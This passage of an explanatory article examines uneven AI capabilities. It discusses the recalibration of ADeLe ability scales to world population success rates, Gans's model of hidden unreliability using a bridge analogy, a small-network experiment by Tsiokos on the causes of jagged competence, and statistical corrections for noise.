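Only the robot figure is recent, and according to the review, agents have since improved greatly on GAIA. The table shows how uneven AI has been, not the current profile of one system.

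The gaps in different rows also aren't comparable, as Margondai and colleagues acknowledge. One row uses scientific experts, another uses doctors without their normal tools, and the last assumes that people can do the tasks. The gap also depends on the time limit. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

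### Calibrating the scales to the world's population

The recalibration of the ADeLe scales by Romero and colleagues replaces these different comparison groups with a single one, the whole world's population. It has four steps:

1. Collect text questions with known human success rates. The sources are two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, a test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, which 189 people in the US and UK took.
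2. Have a language model rate what each question demands.
3. Give a language model the question, its answer, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test. Ask it what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.
4. Convert this percentage into a level.

One PISA question gives a formula connecting a man's step length to his steps per minute, and asks for the walking speed of someone whose steps are 0.8 metres long. In the PISA sample, 19% of 15-year-olds got it right. If *p* is the estimated success rate for the world, the level is

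$$L=-\log_{10}p$$

An estimate of 8% for the walking question would put it at level 1.1. (Romero and colleagues also use a version of the formula that adds half a level, which doesn't affect the comparisons below.)

They then compared these levels with the ADeLe ratings, using for each scale the questions on which that demand was highest. They fitted a straight line through the average calculated level at each rating. If the line has slope *m*, one step on the scale divides the share of people who succeed by 10<sup>*m*</sup>:

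| Group of scales | Factor by which success falls at each level |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention and scan | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

Going from level 1 to level 5 therefore makes success over 600 times rarer for knowledge, but only about six times rarer for comprehension. A system at level 5 on both scales would be much further ahead of most people in knowledge than in comprehension. This fits the conclusion that AI stands higher on knowledge than on the other scales, but Romero and colleagues don't give a table of AI levels, so readers can't check how large the difference is.

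The conclusion also depends on how people specialise. Suppose that in each of 50 fields, 1% of people can answer a typical specialist question. A system that can answer such questions in all 50 fields will reach level 2 in each, even though specialists can match it in their own fields. Its broad knowledge looks exceptional compared with that of a randomly chosen person, but may be less useful to a hospital that already employs specialists.

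### How far to trust the extrapolation

To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. A simple alternative is to assume that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Test | Language models | Reusing the subgroup's rate |
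|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 6.8 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR but not on TIMSS, where they were also worse at ranking questions by difficulty. Their estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the countries' own rates. On PISA, the errors were between 8.7 and 11.2 points.

The TIMSS results also varied by country, with an average correlation of 0.59 for a group that included the US, England and Australia, and 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret the difference as a measure of cultural distance from the models' training data. Whatever the cause, the variation is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

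Extrapolating to the whole world is much harder than this test. Each subgroup in the test was already part of the sample whose result the models had to predict, but we can infer little about toddlers or adults who never went to school from a sample of 15-year-old students. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the errors the paper reports for the world estimates can only measure how far those estimates are from the original samples' results.

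Those distances still show how much the language models disagree. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's world estimates differ from the sample's rates by 9 points on average, and the other four models' estimates differ by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average.

Even small errors matter for hard questions because the levels are logarithmic. An error that turns 50% into 46% changes the level by only 0.04, but one that turns 5% into 1% changes it by 0.7. Hard questions also matter most for comparing strong AI systems with people. Finally, each line passes through at most five averages, and the line for mind modelling, which has few hard questions, slopes the wrong way.

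The calibration is good evidence that a level doesn't mean the same thing on every scale, but it is not accurate enough to measure how much larger a system's lead over people is in knowledge than in, say, comprehension. Giving a few dozen of the questions to representative samples of people in countries outside the original data would show whether the estimates can be improved.

### Gans's model of hidden unreliability

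Unevenness would cause less trouble if users could see where a system was unreliable. Gans models what happens when they can't by placing tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its estimates are less reliable where the gaps between known answers are wider, which Gans compares to the planks of a bridge sagging more when the pylons are farther apart.

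Suppose a bridge has alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but short spans make up 20% of the distance a walker covers and long spans make up 80%. The average span the walker experiences, weighted by distance, is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random positions, the average span that a walker experiences is twice the ordinary average.

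In the mathematical version, the right answer wanders randomly from one task to the next. At distance *u* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{u(X-u)}{X}$$

The error is zero at the known points and averages *X*/6 across a span of length *X*. Using the AI gives a payoff of 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the error and *q* is larger when errors do little harm or are easy to catch. Not using it gives zero. Suppose *q* = 1. Someone who looks only at the average span expects an error of 5/6 and a payoff of 0.17. But the average error in use is 6.8/6, so the true payoff is −0.13. A user who could see the known points would use the AI on the 2-metre spans, where the average payoff is 0.67.

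Doubling the number of pylons shortens the 2- and 8-metre spans to 1 and 4 metres, but walkers still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures continue as benchmark scores rise. The result depends on adding pylons evenly. If developers put all the new pylons in the 8-metre spans, those spans would shrink to about 2.7 metres, close to the existing 2-metre ones, and most of the unevenness would disappear.

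Average error also differs from experienced error only if the benchmark counts every gap equally. A benchmark with questions sampled at random from real use would measure the experienced error correctly, but users still couldn't tell from its average which of their tasks were risky. This limitation is the more robust part of the argument. An assessor could supply that information. Users can also learn it from experience, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

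### An experiment on the causes

Gans assumes that a system's knowledge has gaps but doesn't explain why training leaves them. The cause is hard to study in a large model because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained small neural networks on an invented game with fully known rules.

In each round, four records place weights in five slots. The board is low if the total in slot 1 is 12 units or less, neutral if it is 13 to 23, and high if it is 24 or more. A high board turns a hidden mode on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low, a 25% chance of being neutral and a 25% chance of being high. When the mode is on, the chances are 25% for low, 25% for neutral and 50% for high. The network has to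 predict these probabilities from the records.

On average, the networks predicted almost perfectly. On specially constructed sequences, however, the predicted and true probabilities differed by up to about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The probabilities for the two modes differ by the same amount, so the worst prediction was about as wrong as if the network had mistaken one mode for the other.

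To test what the networks had learned about the totals, Tsiokos then trained a simple program, called a probe, to read them from each network's internal state. The probe was right about slot 1 in 97–98% of cases, but about the other slots in only 5–10%. Only slot 1 affects the prediction, so training did little to reward tracking the others. A new task that used slot 3 would look just as easy to a person, but the networks would probably need more training to do it, which is a simple example of unevenness between similar-looking tasks.

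The networks also tended to misclassify boards whose slot-1 total was close to 12 or 24. Near these totals, two boards that differ by a single unit can need different predictions, so these mistakes resemble uneven performance on near-identical instances.

Further experiments found other causes:

- Some networks had learned the totals but made little use of them. Feeding their own computed totals into the prediction reduced misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
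- The form of the information mattered. With exact totals, networks misread between 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals arrived as ordinary numbers.
- Training on the prediction could damage the arithmetic. After a single update, a component that had computed every total exactly began to make mistakes, unless Tsiokos blocked the update from reaching it.

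Some failures remained even with exact totals. Tsiokos ran most conditions with only three random starting points. The networks were far smaller than any language model, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the same causes operate in larger systems. A similar test on a language model would need a task whose intermediate steps researchers can check, such as long multiplication.

### Noise and human expectations

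Some jaggedness may be only noise, so small slices call for caution because their scores vary by chance. An evaluator can correct for this by taking the observed variance between tasks and subtracting the variance expected from sampling. Suppose a system averages 80% on tasks with 50 questions each, and its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The true differences then have a standard deviation of about √(100 − 32), or 8.2 points, so most of the observed variance reflects real differences between tasks.

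Comparisons between rewordings need a similar correction, because a model that samples its answers at random may give different answers to the same wording. If the model had an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt, its results on two wordings would differ for 42% of questions on average, even if wording had no effect. In the earlier example, the results differed for 60 of the 100 questions, so the wording probably mattered.

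A deeper objection is that jaggedness reflects human expectations. Nobody calls a calculator jagged for multiplying long numbers but being unable to read, because nobody expects those abilities to go together. People judge which tasks are similar or easy from their own experience, but the same tasks may not be similar or easy for an AI system trained very differently. Human abilities would also look jagged by a standard that treated mental arithmetic and conversation as equally easy.

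This objection is strongest for unevenness between capabilities, because comparing levels on two scales requires a common unit, and the best available one comes from human success rates. It is weaker for similar-looking tasks. People still judge which tasks are similar, but their judgment is not arbitrary, because both AI systems and people usually succeed less often as the rated demands rise. The objection hardly applies to rewordings that keep the meaning, since the correct answer is the same by definition and a system that reliably misses one version has made a mistake by any standard.

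An unexpected failure can do harm even if it is better evidence about human expectations than about the system, because people use those expectations to decide what to delegate. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answers probably had no reason to think the business case was harder for the model than the product launch.
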